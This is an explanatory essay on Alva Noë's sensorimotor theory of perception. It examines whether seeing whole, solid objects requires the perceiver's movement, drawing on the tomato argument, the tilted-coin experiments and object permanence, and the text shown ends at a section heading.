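# Noë's sensorimotor theory of perception, and whether seeing whole objects requires moving through space

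## What Noë's theory says

According to the sensorimotor theory of perception, perceiving is a skilled activity in which a creature draws on an implicit grasp of how its own movements change what reaches its senses. Alva Noë, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, and J. Kevin O'Regan, an experimental psychologist in Paris, set out the theory in a 2001 article, and Noë developed it in his book *Action in Perception* (2004). He called it the enactive approach for many years, but announced in 2015 that he now preferred "actionism". A tomato on a table looks like a whole, rounded object although only its near side faces the viewer. Noë explains this by appealing to what the viewer could do, such as walk round the table. Whether a perceiver therefore has to move through space to see whole objects depends a good deal on which part of the theory one takes seriously.

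### The view Noë opposes

People tend to think of seeing as like photography. You open your eyes and receive a sharp picture of the scene, and moving, like carrying a camera, only changes the vantage point and plays no part in the picture itself. In *Précis of Action in Perception*, a summary of his book, Noë (2006) adds the example of a boxer. Training explains how the boxer acquired his left hook, but the force of the punch does not depend on how he learned it.

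The philosopher Susan Hurley named this the input-output picture, in which the world affects the mind through perception, the mind affects the world through action, and thought happens in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception* quotes her description of it as the view that "changes in output are merely a means to changes in input". People who hold this view accept that we turn our heads to see things, but they deny that turning the head, or knowing how to, is any part of seeing.

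Noë argues that the capacities to perceive, act and think cannot be separated even in principle, whereas the input-output picture requires that they can be. He doubts that anyone can really conceive of the separation. He holds that all perception, including vision, works like touch. A blind person learns the layout of a cluttered room over time, by tapping their way around it. Similarly, no single sensation is the feel of a rectangle. A person holding a box feels its shape because the sensations change in a certain order as their hands move along an edge and reach a corner.

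### Sensorimotor contingencies and the knowledge of them

A sensorimotor contingency is a regular way in which sensory stimulation changes when the perceiver moves. For example, a door fills more of your field of view as you walk towards it, and a radio gets louder as you approach. When you walk round a chair, its outline changes, and one leg comes into view while another disappears behind the seat.

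O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, divide sensorimotor contingencies by their source. Some come from the sense organ. When the eye rotates, the image shifts and distorts across the curved retina, and when it blinks, the image vanishes. Blinking doesn't affect what we hear, but turning the head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other. They propose that these differences make seeing unlike hearing, so there is no need to attribute a special visual quality to the optic nerve. Other contingencies come from the objects, and these are the ones that matter for seeing whole objects. We see only the facing side of an opaque object, and parts of it appear and disappear as we move around it.

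O'Regan and Noë's best worked example is a straight line. Suppose the line is very long and you slide your gaze along it. Its image still falls on the same receptors in the eye, so the stimulation does not change. If you move your gaze off the line, the stimulation changes drastically. This holds however badly the optics bend the image or the nerves scramble the signal, because it is a fact about straight lines. A perceiver could therefore detect straightness from the way stimulation changes with movement, without anything straight in the head. They generalise that the visual quality of a shape is the set of all the distortions it would undergo if it or the perceiver moved, and that the brain extracts laws from this infinite set.

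In his book, Noë puts the same idea in terms of perspectival shape, the flat outline an object projects towards a viewpoint. A round plate seen at a slant has an elliptical perspectival shape. Briscoe (2008) quotes a sentence from the book saying that to see the plate as round is to see that ellipse and to understand how it would vary with one's "(possible or actual) movements". Because the movements need only be possible, a person can see the plate as round while staying still. For Noë, the ellipse is a relation between the plate and a place, not a mental picture, and anyone who stands in that place can see it.

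Besides the regularities themselves, perception requires that the perceiver has mastered them. O'Regan and Noë compare a missile that homes in on an aircraft. As the missile turns left, the target's image shifts right, and a working guidance system adjusts for such changes. If the system breaks, the camera still registers the image, but the missile can't use it properly. A perceiver's mastery of these sensorimotor contingencies, or sensorimotor knowledge, is practical and mostly hard to put into words. Few of us could describe how the image of a convex surface deforms as the eye moves over it, yet new glasses make a room seem to swim for a day because the old regularities no longer hold. Noë emphasizes the stronger disruption caused by goggles that invert or reverse the light entering the eyes. For full visual awareness, O'Regan and Noë also require the perceiver to be using this mastery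 in thought and planning. A driver deep in conversation may steer well behind a red car without being aware that it is red.

The theory has many precursors. George Berkeley argued in 1709 that sight tells us about distance only by leading us to expect what we would touch if we moved a certain distance. In the nineteenth century Hermann von Helmholtz held that we locate things in the visual field by the effort of will it would take to turn our eyes to them, and Edmund Husserl, in lectures of 1907, traced visual space to the experience of moving the eyes, head and body. James Gibson pointed out that a moving animal can tell a hidden surface from a destroyed one because it can bring the hidden surface back into view by retracing its steps. Richard Held proposed in 1961 that perceivers store the sensory consequences of their own movements and compare new ones with them. O'Regan and Noë name the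 neuroscientist Donald MacKay as their main inspiration. MacKay observed that a hand resting on a bottle receives very little stimulation, yet we feel a bottle because the brain is tuned to what would happen if the hand slid up to the neck.

### Why "constitutes" is stronger than "helps"

Noë's central claim is that sensorimotor knowledge partly constitutes the ability to perceive, meaning that it is part of what that ability is. He remarks that most recent work on perception and action stops short of this claim. *Sensorimotor theory and enactivism* (Degenaar and O'Regan, 2015) explains the difference between causing and constituting with the example of a stone bridge. Builders may need scaffolding to put up a certain kind of bridge, but the scaffolding is not part of the bridge, so even a necessary cause can fail to be a constituent. If movement is like the scaffolding, perception depends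 on it causally. Noë thinks that sensorimotor knowledge is a constituent of the ability to perceive, as the stones are of the bridge.

Thompson (2025), in *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds*, contrasts the sensorimotor theory with Gibson's. For Gibson, a moving animal picks up patterns that were already in the light, and it makes no difference whether the animal walks or is carried. On Thompson's reading, the sensorimotor theory places the patterns in the loop between moving and sensing, so someone who moves and someone who is moved in exactly the same way might perceive different things.

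The philosopher Ned Block objects that perception may depend on movement only as an effect depends on its cause, which would not show that movement is a constituent of perception. Loughlin strengthens this objection in *Sensorimotor knowledge and the radical alternative*. If the theory requires only that a perceiver acquired the knowledge through past action, a critic can reply that past action tuned the brain, and that the tuned brain is now enough for perception. Noë insists that we use the knowledge whenever we perceive, so his theory depends heavily on what that knowledge is. The objection also limits what experiments can show. Poor vision in an animal that never moved itself fits both the causal and the constitutive readings, but a creature that perceived normally with no sensorimotor knowledge would refute Noë's theory.

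Noë claims that a perceiver must grasp how stimulation depends on movement. Readers often take him to claim that perception exists to guide action, but he does not. He accepts that people often look at things, such as clouds and paintings, without acting on them, and that some patients with brain damage can report where a thing is but cannot reach for it accurately. He replies that someone can grasp how stimulation depends on movement without being able to guide a hand by sight. This reply is fair, but Noë also says that skilled reaching is not enough to show normal sensorimotor knowledge, so neither success nor failure at reaching, the most convenient behavioural test, can settle whether someone has it.

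### What kind of knowledge it is

Silverman (2017), in *Bodily skill and internal representation in sensorimotor perception*, distinguishes two readings of the theory. On one, sensorimotor knowledge is a bodily ability, like the ability to ride a bicycle. Brain processes that represent the road may help a cyclist, but they are not what cycling consists of. On the other reading, the knowledge is an internal representation of sensorimotor contingencies, the ways stimulation changes with movement, and perceiving means using that representation. Scientists have developed the theory both ways. Anil Seth recasts it as a predictive model in the brain, and Alexander Maye and Andreas Engel build representations of contingencies into robot controllers, while others work with dynamical systems that contain no representations. Silverman prefers the skill reading but sees a difficulty in it, because know-how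 is knowledge of how to do something, and a change in stimulation that would follow a movement is not something one does.

Expectation looks like a middle way. O'Regan and Noë quote Gilbert Ryle on a person looking at a thimble, who is ready to anticipate how it would look from closer up but is not actually anticipating anything. In a review also titled *Action in Perception*, Pace (2005) doubts that this avoids representation. He cannot see how to make sense of an expectation without one representation of how things look now and another of how they would look after a movement. His doubt seems right for any expectation with definite content, such as that a red curved surface will come into view on the left. It has less force against a mere readiness to be surprised if the tomato turns out to be a hollow shell.

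Noë accepts that the brain contains representations and that perception may even need them, but he denies that seeing consists in building an internal model of the scene. This is a milder position than his slogans suggest. He also resists the philosopher Jason Stanley's view that all know-how is knowledge of facts, because he thinks understanding any fact already takes practical ability. Daniel Hutto goes further and would drop knowledge from the theory altogether. Loughlin reports that Hutto thinks facts about our bodies and how we engage with things determine the character of experience, whether or not we know those facts in any sense.

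If sensorimotor knowledge is a stored set of predictions, something that has never had a body could in principle have it, but that is much harder to believe if the knowledge is a bodily skill.

O'Regan and Noë's views have diverged. In *The enactive approach*, Noë (2021) says that "sensorimotor knowledge enactivism" would be a better name, since knowledge of the contingencies explains perception and their mere existence does not. He attributes this knowledge to the whole animal, at a level of habit somewhere between the person and the brain, and sees little prospect of explaining how the world shows up for us in the manner of physics or chemistry. He also holds that perceiving requires concepts, though he has a low standard for what counts as having one. Degenaar and O'Regan begin with "sensing capacities", which even a missile guidance system has, and count as a perceiver anything that can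 use such capacities in a wide range of situations. They consider the perceiver conscious when it can also use them in planning, thought or speech. They see no need for anything further that only living things have, and so oppose Thompson, who ties mind to the self-maintaining organisation of organisms. O'Regan has even objected to the word "enactive", which he and a co-author say "leads to confusion" (quoted in Taraborelli and Mossio 2008). Noë has stayed closer to Thompson. He used to insist that we make experience and not the world, but by 2021 he thought the difference smaller than he had supposed.

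### Four abilities

"Seeing whole objects" covers several abilities. If a dog stands behind a railing, you see one dog, not a row of furry strips. Psychologists call this amodal completion, perceiving a partly hidden thing as continuing behind what hides it. You also see the tomato as solid and as having a back, although nothing stands in front of it, and this is called volumetric completion. When a ball rolls out of sight under the sofa, you treat it as still existing and as being under the sofa, which is object permanence. Finally, you may be able to say how a chair would look from the doorway. Someone can have one of these abilities without another. A person with an architect's plan can say how a house would look from a given spot without ever having seen it, and a child can keep track of the ball under the sofa without knowing what is painted on its far side.

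O'Regan and Noë's theory treats things behind you differently from partly hidden objects. You know that turning round would reveal the wall behind you, but blinking or shifting your eyes now doesn't change how the wall affects you, so you have no impression of seeing it. When an object is partly hidden, a small head movement uncovers some parts and covers others. They say this is typical of seeing, so you have the impression of seeing the object, or of "almost" seeing it. On the 2001 account, vision therefore doesn't include things wholly out of sight, although you may faintly feel their presence, as when you stand with your back to a precipice. In his later writing, however, Noë counts the space behind your head, and what lies beyond the walls, as part of the presence of the world when you look at a tomato.

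Predicting how an object will look from elsewhere is an imperfect test of sensorimotor knowledge, though it comes closest to what that knowledge is supposed to be. The knowledge Noë describes is implicit, so a person might draw a chair from behind very badly and still see it as a solid chair, and the woman with the architect's plan predicts how the house will look without perceiving it.

### Four ways to require movement

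The statement that perception requires movement can likewise mean several things, and the evidence against one of them often leaves the others standing.

| Claim | What it requires | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Movement-now | The perceiver is moving, at least its eyes, while it perceives | Someone perceives an object with eyes and body still |
| Movement-history | The perceiver has moved itself in the past and learned to perceive objects by doing so | A creature perceives objects without ever having moved itself |
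| Know-how | The perceiver has sensorimotor knowledge, however it came by it | A creature perceives objects with no grasp of how movement would change its stimulation |
| Varied-views | A learner gets input from many viewpoints, whoever or whatever does the moving | A learner confined to one fixed view comes to perceive solid objects |

Noë holds the know-how claim. He says paralysed people can see because they still understand what movement would do to stimulation. Some wording in the 2001 article sounds more like the movement-now claim, since O'Regan and Noë write that the animal must be exploring its environment and exercising its mastery now. But they concede that observers can pick out a target from pictures shown at a rate of one every 125 milliseconds, too fast for an eye movement, and they call this an exceptional kind of seeing. In their defence they cite an experiment by Tatjana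 Nazir and O'Regan, in which people learned to tell apart three unfamiliar symbols that disappeared whenever the eyes moved. Learning took hundreds of trials, and people often failed when a symbol appeared only half a degree from its usual place. The experiment shows how much eye movements help in learning a new shape, but not that a still eye sees nothing. Noë also notes that an image held perfectly steady on the retina fades from view, but he attributes this to something like sensory fatigue, which makes movement a causal requirement of the receptors.

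Noë goes beyond the know-how claim when he discusses learning. He writes that "only through self-movement can one test and so learn" the patterns of dependence, to explain why kittens that others moved about failed to develop normal depth perception. This is a version of the movement-history claim, and it does not follow from the rest of the theory, since an animal might have evolved to have sensorimotor knowledge at birth. It is also hard to separate from the varied-views claim, because any animal that has walked about has seen its surroundings from many places. Separating the two would require a learner who receives all the views but does none of the moving. Gibson's indifference to who does the moving suggests that such a learner should do well enough, while Noë's remark implies that it should not.

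## The argument from the unseen side of an object

Noë's main argument for the know-how claim starts from a tomato whose far side you cannot see. If the argument works, a creature without sensorimotor knowledge could not see solid objects as solid. The argument rests mostly on what it is like to see things, which philosophers describe in different ways. Psychologists have tested a related claim, that a tilted coin looks elliptical as well as round.

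### The steps

Noë (2006), in *Experience of the world in time*, gives a short version of the argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. When you look at a tomato, it looks to you like a whole, solid thing with a back.
2. Only the near side reflects light into your eyes, so strictly speaking you do not see the back.
3. You do not merely judge, infer or guess that the back is there.
4. You do not picture the back either, as if you were somehow seeing it without seeing it.
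5. It feels as if the back is there to be seen and you know how to bring it into view.
6. So the back is present to you because you implicitly understand that a movement of your eyes or body, or of the tomato, would reveal it.

Noë compares a tomato with a closed purse to show that we do not merely infer an object's unseen back. You may be sure there is money in the purse, but that is something you think, whereas the tomato looks like more than a façade. Kim (2024), in *Naïve realism and sensorimotor theory*, describes seeing an apple on a desk, walking towards it and discovering that it is only a realistic depiction. When you go back to where you started, it no longer looks solid. This suggests that the sense of a back is part of how the object looks, but also that what you have learned can change how it looks, which gives some support to the view that inference is involved.

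The last step is an inference to the best explanation. Noë rules out two accounts of the back's presence and offers a third as the best fit with how the experience feels, so anyone with another good account can accept the earlier steps and reject his conclusion. The opening step may also claim too much. *Do we visually experience objects' occluded parts* defines perceiving an object as experiencing a separate, voluminous thing that fills space in three dimensions. A tomato could look like that without its back in particular being part of the experience.

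If the tomato is a sphere of radius r, viewed with one eye from a distance d from its centre, the lines of sight that just graze it touch it along a circle in a plane r²/d in front of the centre. The viewer therefore sees a cap of height r − r²/d. A cap of height h has an area of 2πrh and the whole sphere has an area of 4πr², so the visible fraction is (1 − r/d)/2. For a tomato of radius 3.5 cm at 50 cm, that is about 46% of the surface. Moving the head 5 cm to one side would reveal about another 1.6% at one edge and hide as much at the other. A distant viewer sees almost half the surface, and moving a quarter of the way round the tomato reveals a further 25%.

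### Presence as access

Noë thinks the back of a tomato is only the most obvious example of something we experience without fully taking it in. Even the side facing you has more detail than you can take in at once. In one of O'Regan's demonstrations, a car in the middle of a street photograph slowly turns from red to blue. People who aren't attending to the colour miss the change, but the car never seems colourless to them. Noë concludes that the colour was present in their experience because they could have attended to it. On his view, we experience the world because we have access to it, and our access to the front and back of a tomato differs only in degree.

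This treats two different problems as one. Light from the car reaches your eyes the whole time, so you need only attend to it, but no light from the back of the tomato reaches your eyes, however hard you attend. An explanation of why a scene seems full of detail might therefore not explain why a tomato looks solid, and change blindness is evidence only about detail.

The philosopher Andy Clark tested the idea of access with an example from Sean Kelly. A soprano holds a high note for so long that you seem to hear how long it has lasted. Nobody can get back to the earlier part of the note, so access to it cannot be what you experience. Noë replies that the earlier sounds don't seem to be there now in the way the back of the tomato does. You hear the present sound as a continuation, and your access is to the singer, who is still holding the note. Noë describes the experience fairly, but he concedes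 that an experience can be about something beyond the present stimulation without giving access to it. A critic may then ask why the back of the tomato needs a different explanation.

### Seeing the round coin through the ellipse

Noë's account of the plate seen at a slant works in a parallel way, which a coin can illustrate. If you tilt a coin by 60 degrees about its vertical axis, it projects an ellipse half as wide as it is high, because the cosine of 60 degrees is one half. An oval disc of those proportions, facing you squarely, projects the same ellipse. But if you are some way off and walk 10 degrees round towards the coin's face, the width of its ellipse grows from 0.50 to 0.64 of its height, whereas the same movement narrows the oval's projection slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49. On Noë's account, you see a round coin and not an oval one because you grasp this difference.

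Noë means this to settle an old dispute. Sense-datum theorists hold that when you look at a tilted plate, you directly see something elliptical and mental, and see the plate only indirectly. Some naïve realists, who hold that we simply see the things around us, reply that the plate does not look elliptical in any sense. Noë thinks each side is partly right, because we see both how things are and how they look from where we are. For him, seeing how a thing looks is a way of seeing the thing, just as holding someone's hand is a way of holding that person.

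Briscoe (2008), in *Vision, Action, and Make-Perceive*, denies that we ordinarily see perspectival shapes. He thinks a person who notices the ellipse is imagining a flat patch, laid over the scene, that would just cover the plate. He calls this "make-perceive". He also argues that we can pick out flat outlines only because we have already seen surfaces arranged in depth, so we cannot come to see the plate as round by first seeing the ellipse. *Against Noë's Perspectivism* adds that seeing a scene from a perspective does not imply seeing its perspectival properties, which people usually notice only with practice.

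### The tilted-coin experiments

Jorge Morales, Axel Bax and Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Sustained representation of perspectival shape*, used a search task to test whether a tilted circle looks oval in some way. Participants looked at two coins and had to pick out the truly oval one as fast as they could. The other coin was always circular, and it either faced them or was tilted so that its projection matched the oval's. If the tilted coin looks oval in some way, it should make the oval one harder to find. Morales, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, compares this to looking for a red book, which is harder to find among orange books than among green ones. People did respond more slowly when the circular coin was tilted, in nine experiments with variations in size, shape, movement and viewing time, including some with real laser-cut coins.

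In *Shape, perspective, and what is and is not perceived*, Burge and Burge (2022), a vision scientist and a philosopher, argue that the experiments show nothing about perspectival shape. When the two outlines match, participants have to rely on shading, highlights and the visible rim of the tilted coin. These are weaker evidence of true shape, so participants answer more slowly. A better design could not remove this difficulty, because participants could not tell the two coins apart by outline alone. The Burges also noticed that participants made more mistakes with the tilted coin. In the first experiment, participants were right 94.6% of the time with the tilted coin and 98.5% of the time when the circle faced them. Experiments with larger slowdowns also tended to have larger drops in accuracy.

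In *Empirical Evidence for Perspectival Similarity*, Morales and Firestone reply that we should expect slower and less accurate answers if the coins look alike. The rim and the shading are extra differences between the coins, so they ought to make the task easier. The worry about weak evidence is harder to dismiss, and several of the experiments bear on it. In one, participants had to look at the coins for a full second before answering. In others, real coins sat in plain view for nearly half an hour, and everyone had already named the shapes perfectly when not hurried. The slowdown persisted, which makes it unlikely that people were slow only because they hadn't yet worked out the true shape, though Morales and Firestone accept that the matter remains open. They also point out that the Burges themselves say we are "commonly aware of some elliptical shape" when we look at a tilted plate.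 The Burges hold that we sense this shape without perceiving it.

The more serious difficulty for Noë is that the similarity need not be conscious. Henke and Weksler (2024), in *(Un)conscious Perspectival Shape and Attention Guidance in Visual Search*, attribute the slowdown to an early stage of search, in which the visual system sorts likely targets from unlikely ones before the person attends to any of them. If that stage uses flat outlines, both the oval and the tilted circle pass, and the person has to check both. They cite experiments by Ulrich Ansorge and Odmar Neumann in which a shape flashed too briefly for people to see still sped up or slowed down their search, but only when it resembled what they were looking for. Jonathan Cohen, commenting on Morales's account, similarly argues that a reaction time covers every step up to the key press, so we cannot tell from it which step caused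 the delay.

The experiments make it hard to believe that the mind discards the ellipse once it has worked out that the coin is round. But Noë's theory also requires that people see the roundness by way of the ellipse and their grasp of how it would change, and a search task doesn't test that.

### How much must a viewer know about the object?

Briscoe's most general objection is that Noë confuses seeing shape with recognising objects. For Briscoe, seeing shape means seeing how the visible surfaces slant and curve away from you. Differences between the two eyes' images, shading, texture and the way things shift as you move carry information about this. Recognising an object's solid shape from any side goes beyond seeing shape in this sense and draws on stored knowledge of the object.

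Noë compares what the perceiver grasps with an aspect graph, a device from research on object recognition. Each node stands for a distinct view of an object, and each link for a movement from one view to the next. The vision scientist Jan Koenderink counted one view for a globe, 26 for a cube (one for each face, edge and corner that can point towards you) and more than 100,000 for a sculpture by Giambologna. Yet you can see the shape of an unfamiliar rock on a beach. Briscoe adds that people with associative visual agnosia, who cannot recognise objects because of brain damage, may still see depth and reach for things normally.

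This is a good objection to the account of the coin. A coin's roundness belongs to the face turned towards you, so the slant of that face may be all you need to see. The tomato is different, because however much you see of the near side, you get no information from the far side. Even here, Briscoe's argument limits the knowledge Noë can require. You expect an unfamiliar rock to have a back without knowing what the back is like, so the knowledge can only be very general, perhaps that the surface continues around the rock and that moving would show more of it.

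Briscoe also objects that Noë makes perception too intellectual. In *Concept Pluralism, Direct Perception, and the Fragility of Presence*, Noë answers this kind of charge by comparing perception to reading. A scholar may have to work out whether the marks on a painted robe are writing, but a fluent reader looking at a page just sees words. Both use understanding, but only the scholar makes a judgement. Noë thinks sensorimotor knowledge is like the reader's understanding. The comparison shows that knowledge can shape how things look without any reasoning that we notice. Reading plainly requires such knowledge, but the comparison doesn't show that seeing a solid object does.

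### Do we see only the near side?

Leddington (2009), in *Perceptual Presence*, disputes the premise that we strictly see only the near side. He takes the argument from Thompson Clarke, who asked exactly how much of a tomato we see. Leddington thinks asking how much of the tomato affected your eyes is as odd as asking how much of a baseball broke a window. He considers counting as seen anything whose absence would have changed the experience, but then the legs of the table count, since the tomato would fall without them. He concludes that when we talk of seeing the surface, we are really talking of seeing a look, which half a tomato could share. Noë's comparison with holding someone's hand therefore fails, because a hand is part of a person but a look is not part of a tomato. And because many things can share a look, seeing the look can't be how we come to see this particular tomato.

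Leddington can accept that 46% of the surface has a clear line to the eye and still deny that this is all we see. But Noë can drop the claim about what we strictly see and state his puzzle in terms of light. No light from the far side reaches you, and a façade would send your eye the same light as the tomato does, so why does the tomato look as if it has a far side? Leddington, a naïve realist, says that the tomato itself, not a representation of it, gives the experience its character. He still has to explain why the façade would look solid too.

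Kim tries to keep what is right in each position. On his view, we are directly acquainted with the parts of the apple that are in view, and we anticipate how the other parts would appear. The acquaintance ties the experience to this apple, which expectations about looks could not do alone. Kim also adopts Husserl's idea that looking further can fulfil or disappoint an anticipation. You may expect a dimple on the far side without expecting any exact shape, and the expectation becomes definite as you move around the apple. Here Kim improves on Noë, who says little about how an experience gains detail over time. But his view doesn't answer Leddington, because it keeps the division between the parts we see and the parts we don't. Kim allows the anticipations to concern either the viewer's movements or the object's.

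### Filling in the back with imagery

Another explanation, which the philosopher Bence Nanay defends, is that we represent the hidden parts of the things we see through mental imagery. In *Sensorimotor Expectations and the Visual Field*, Cavedon-Taylor thinks that defenders of the sensorimotor theory have not yet shown their explanation to be better, and he describes a case from Mikael Pettersson that imagery seems to explain better. In Michelangelo's *The Deluge*, a few people come over the brow of a hill, and you have the sense of a crowd behind them. You expect that no movement of yours, such as stepping to one side of the painting, will reveal the rest of the crowd, so your sense of it doesn't depend on expecting to bring it into view.

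Noë would rightly say that the crowd isn't present in the way the tomato is, and that nobody takes it to be in the room. But the crowd still looks as if it continues behind the people in front, and his account of hidden parts doesn't explain why. The appeal to imagery has a different problem. An image of the back of a tomato has to show it from a viewpoint you don't occupy, so it is unclear how the image combines with the front you see to make one solid object. Kim similarly objects that adding an image of the hidden part to a view of the near part doesn't yet give you a whole apple. He also thinks that young infants and many animals see solid objects, and doubts that they have the imagination this would require. The force of that second objection depends on how simple imagery can be, and Nanay's opponents can't assume that it is always elaborate and deliberate.

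### Expecting the object to move

Cavedon-Taylor argues that Noë identifies only one of two kinds of expectation that could explain why we see an object as solid. If you expect to see the back of an apple by walking round it, you also expect to see it if someone turns the apple. A quarter turn of the apple reveals the same 25% as walking a quarter of the way round it. Moving the object can reveal any hidden part that you could reveal by moving yourself, so expectations about your own movement are not necessary for seeing the object as solid. Expectations about how objects will move are also common. Someone sitting outside a café watching buses and passers-by has more reason to anticipate their movements than to think about getting up.

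Noë has never denied this. He often adds that the object might move instead, and the version of his argument set out above includes that addition. But it weakens his argument. If expecting the tomato to turn is enough to make it look solid, then the explanation no longer needs the perceiver's body, and we lose the reason for thinking that seeing things as solid takes sensorimotor knowledge.

Anil Seth's version of the theory draws on predictive processing, the view that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input from a model of the world and corrects the model when the predictions fail. As Otworowska, Kwisthout and van Rooij (2014) explain in *Counter-factual mathematics of counterfactual predictive models*, Seth adds that the brain also predicts what input would follow from many possible actions, including ones it never carries out. These are counterfactual predictions, and a model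 with many of them is called counterfactually rich. Seth uses this idea to explain synaesthesia, in which, for example, a printed letter makes someone experience a colour. He thinks the colour doesn't seem to belong to the world because it doesn't change in the right way as the person moves, whereas the tomato does. Seth left out the detailed mathematics, so his proposal is still more of a sketch than a model that one could run.

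Di Paolo (2014), in *The worldly constituents of perceptual presence*, suggests that Seth should shift the emphasis from the brain to the world, because O'Regan and Noë can also be read as saying that mastery of sensorimotor contingencies is not only in the head.

In a passage quoted in *Perceptual presence*, Seth describes the tomato both as "belonging to the world" and as having a back and sides. Wilkinson (2019), in *Distinguishing volumetric content from perceptual presence within a predictive processing framework*, argues that these are distinct and have different explanations. A rotating tomato on a screensaver looks solid because you expect new parts to appear as it turns. But it doesn't look like a thing in the room with you, because you know that if you walked round it you would see the image flatten and then the back of the monitor. Wilkinson concludes that an object looks solid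 because of your expectations about how it would look if it moved, and seems part of your world because of your expectations about how it would look if you moved. He uses "presence" only for this sense of sharing a world with the object, which is narrower than Noë's use.

Wilkinson draws some support from virtual reality. A crude, low-resolution scene that shifts as you turn your head feels more like a place you are in than a detailed one that you steer with a joystick. In one experiment, people stood at the edge of a virtual drop, and their hearts sped up more when the display kept closer pace with their heads. The 3D glasses used in cinemas give you depth while you sit still, and moving your head spoils it. This evidence concerns the feeling of being somewhere, not the unseen sides of objects, but it suggests that a viewer's own movement matters more for seeing where things are in relation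 to the viewer than for seeing them as solid. Wilkinson regards his distinction as a defence of Noë, and adds that volume and presence are never completely separate in embodied creatures. But he has conceded the part of the original argument about the tomato's volume.

### When you can't get to the far side

Noë sometimes writes as if the back of the tomato is present because you really can get at it. He says, for instance, that it is present in so far as he knows that "by the merest movement" he can change his relation to it. That can't be quite right, because an object can still look whole when you are unable to make the movement that would give you access to its back. The tomato doesn't look flat if you are strapped to a chair with your head in a clamp, and a globe in a locked case on the far side of a ravine looks as solid as one on your desk. A good façade also looks whole, although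 it has no back to get at.

So actual access seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient for the experience. The experience depends on your understanding of what would come into view if you or the object moved, whether or not the movement can happen. Noë can accept this, as he does in the case of paralysed people. He says that we can be wrong about whether the back is there, and that his account concerns only how the experience seems. But then the idea that the world itself is within reach explains much less than he suggests, and his explanation depends mostly on the perceiver's expectations. That brings him closer to Seth than he would like, since expectations that are the same for the tomato and the façade look much like representations of a back.

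### What the argument supports

The argument gives good reason to think that people who see a tomato as solid have some expectation, however general, about its far side. But it doesn't show that this expectation must be about their own movements, so it doesn't establish the know-how claim about seeing things as solid.

The know-how claim is more plausible as a claim about seeing an object as located somewhere in relation to oneself. Walking round a tomato reveals the same parts of it as watching it turn, but the two views differ. When the tomato turns, the table and the wall behind it stay still, but when you walk, everything in view shifts, near things more than far ones. A viewer who expected tomatoes to turn but didn't know how walking changes the view would not expect this difference, and might have a poor sense of where the tomato was. This is a reason to think that seeing the world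 from a place in it involves some grasp of one's own movement.

Even this much depends on what adults notice when they look at things, and adults have moved around all their lives. They can't tell by introspection what someone without that history would see, or whether the same expectations could come from evolution or from watching things turn. The argument doesn't bear on the movement-history or varied-views claims, and Noë doesn't offer it in support of the movement-now claim.

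## Objects that are out of sight altogether

Moving your head slightly reveals a little more of a tomato, but it doesn't reveal any of a ball that has rolled behind a sofa. You still take the ball to be there, an ability called object permanence, which Noë's theory partly explains. Someone who knows how their own movements hide and reveal things can use that knowledge to distinguish a hidden object from a destroyed one, but not to work out what the hidden ball is doing.

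### Reversible occlusion

James Gibson distinguished hidden surfaces from destroyed ones using what he called "the principle of reversible occlusion". *Chapter 5 Part 2* (2010), a commentary on his 1979 book, explains that things we lose sight of when we travel one way come back into sight when we travel the other way. If you walk past an open door and the door frame hides a lamp in the room beyond, the lamp will reappear when you walk back, unless it has been destroyed in the meantime. Noë relies on the same fact when he says that an animal's sense of what it can't yet see rests on its knowledge that "by moving it can bring more of what there is into view".

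One explanation may cover both the tomato's back and the missing ball. Gibson (1969) argued in an unpublished manuscript, *A Further Note on Occlusion*, that seeing one surface continue behind another and seeing an object persist after something has covered it are related problems. He linked the second to the tunnel effect, which Albert Michotte had studied. People who watch an object pass behind a screen and come out the other side often see a single unbroken movement, although the middle of it was hidden.

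But Gibson stated the rule about walking only for fixed surfaces. A detached object can turn or roll away by itself, so retracing your steps is a reliable test only for things that stay where they are. If you go back and the ball isn't there, it may have burst or rolled away.

A viewer who never moves can also tell whether an object has been hidden or destroyed. When a ball rolls behind a screen, the screen's edge gradually covers it, leading side first, and the ball reappears at the far edge in the same order. A ball that bursts or fades away disappears differently. Gibson, George Kaplan and two other colleagues made a film of such transitions in 1969. The viewer can therefore use the ball's movement, as well as their own, to tell hiding from destruction, but Noë's theory requires the viewer's own movement to play a larger role.

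### A ball behind a screen

Suppose you stand 2 m in front of a screen that is 1 m wide, and a ball rolls from left to right along a line 1 m behind the screen, at half a metre per second. The screen hides 1.5 m of the ball's path, so you lose sight of the ball for three seconds (treating it as a point). If you step to the right, the hidden stretch shifts to the left by half the length of your step. After t seconds out of sight the ball has rolled 0.5t metres, and if you have stepped s metres to the right by then, it needs to roll only 1.5 − 0.5s metres to come into view. You therefore see it again once t + s is greater than 3, which takes two seconds if you step a metre to the right, instead of three if you stay still.

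Sensorimotor knowledge includes knowing how a step changes which part of the floor you can see, and this gives you the s in this sum. The t depends on how the ball behaves. Someone who knew exactly how walking changes the view but knew nothing about rolling balls could work out which stretch of floor the screen was hiding, but not where on it the ball was.

To keep track of the ball, you have to remember that it exists, where it is, how it is moving and which object it is. Knowledge of your own movements helps most with position. If you turn round after the ball has stopped behind the screen, you can work out from the turn alone that it is now behind you. The same goes for anything that stays put, including most furniture and much of what an animal needs to find again, such as its nest.

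Sensorimotor knowledge does less to explain our sense that a hidden object still exists. You can go back to check that a stationary object is still there, but you usually expect it to be there without checking, because you expect objects in general to still exist when they are covered. Your expectations about how a hidden object moves depend almost entirely on what you know about the object. You need to know that a rolling ball keeps rolling, slows down on carpet, and stops when it hits a wall.

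When a ball goes behind something and a ball comes out, it may not be the same one. If it emerges after half a second, when it should have taken three, there were probably two balls. One of the tests for video-generating models in Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, focuses on whether a model keeps track of which object is which. Two labelled boxes close over different objects, swap places and open again, and the model has to produce a video in which each object is still in its own box. The viewpoint doesn't need to change, so knowing how one's own movements affect the view doesn't help. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also note that video models often make hidden objects reappear in impossible places.

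A defender of the theory could reply, as with the turning tomato, that expectations about how objects move also count as sensorimotor knowledge. But predicting how a rolling ball will look in two seconds requires knowing how balls roll, which someone who has never pushed one could learn by watching.

### Presence by degrees

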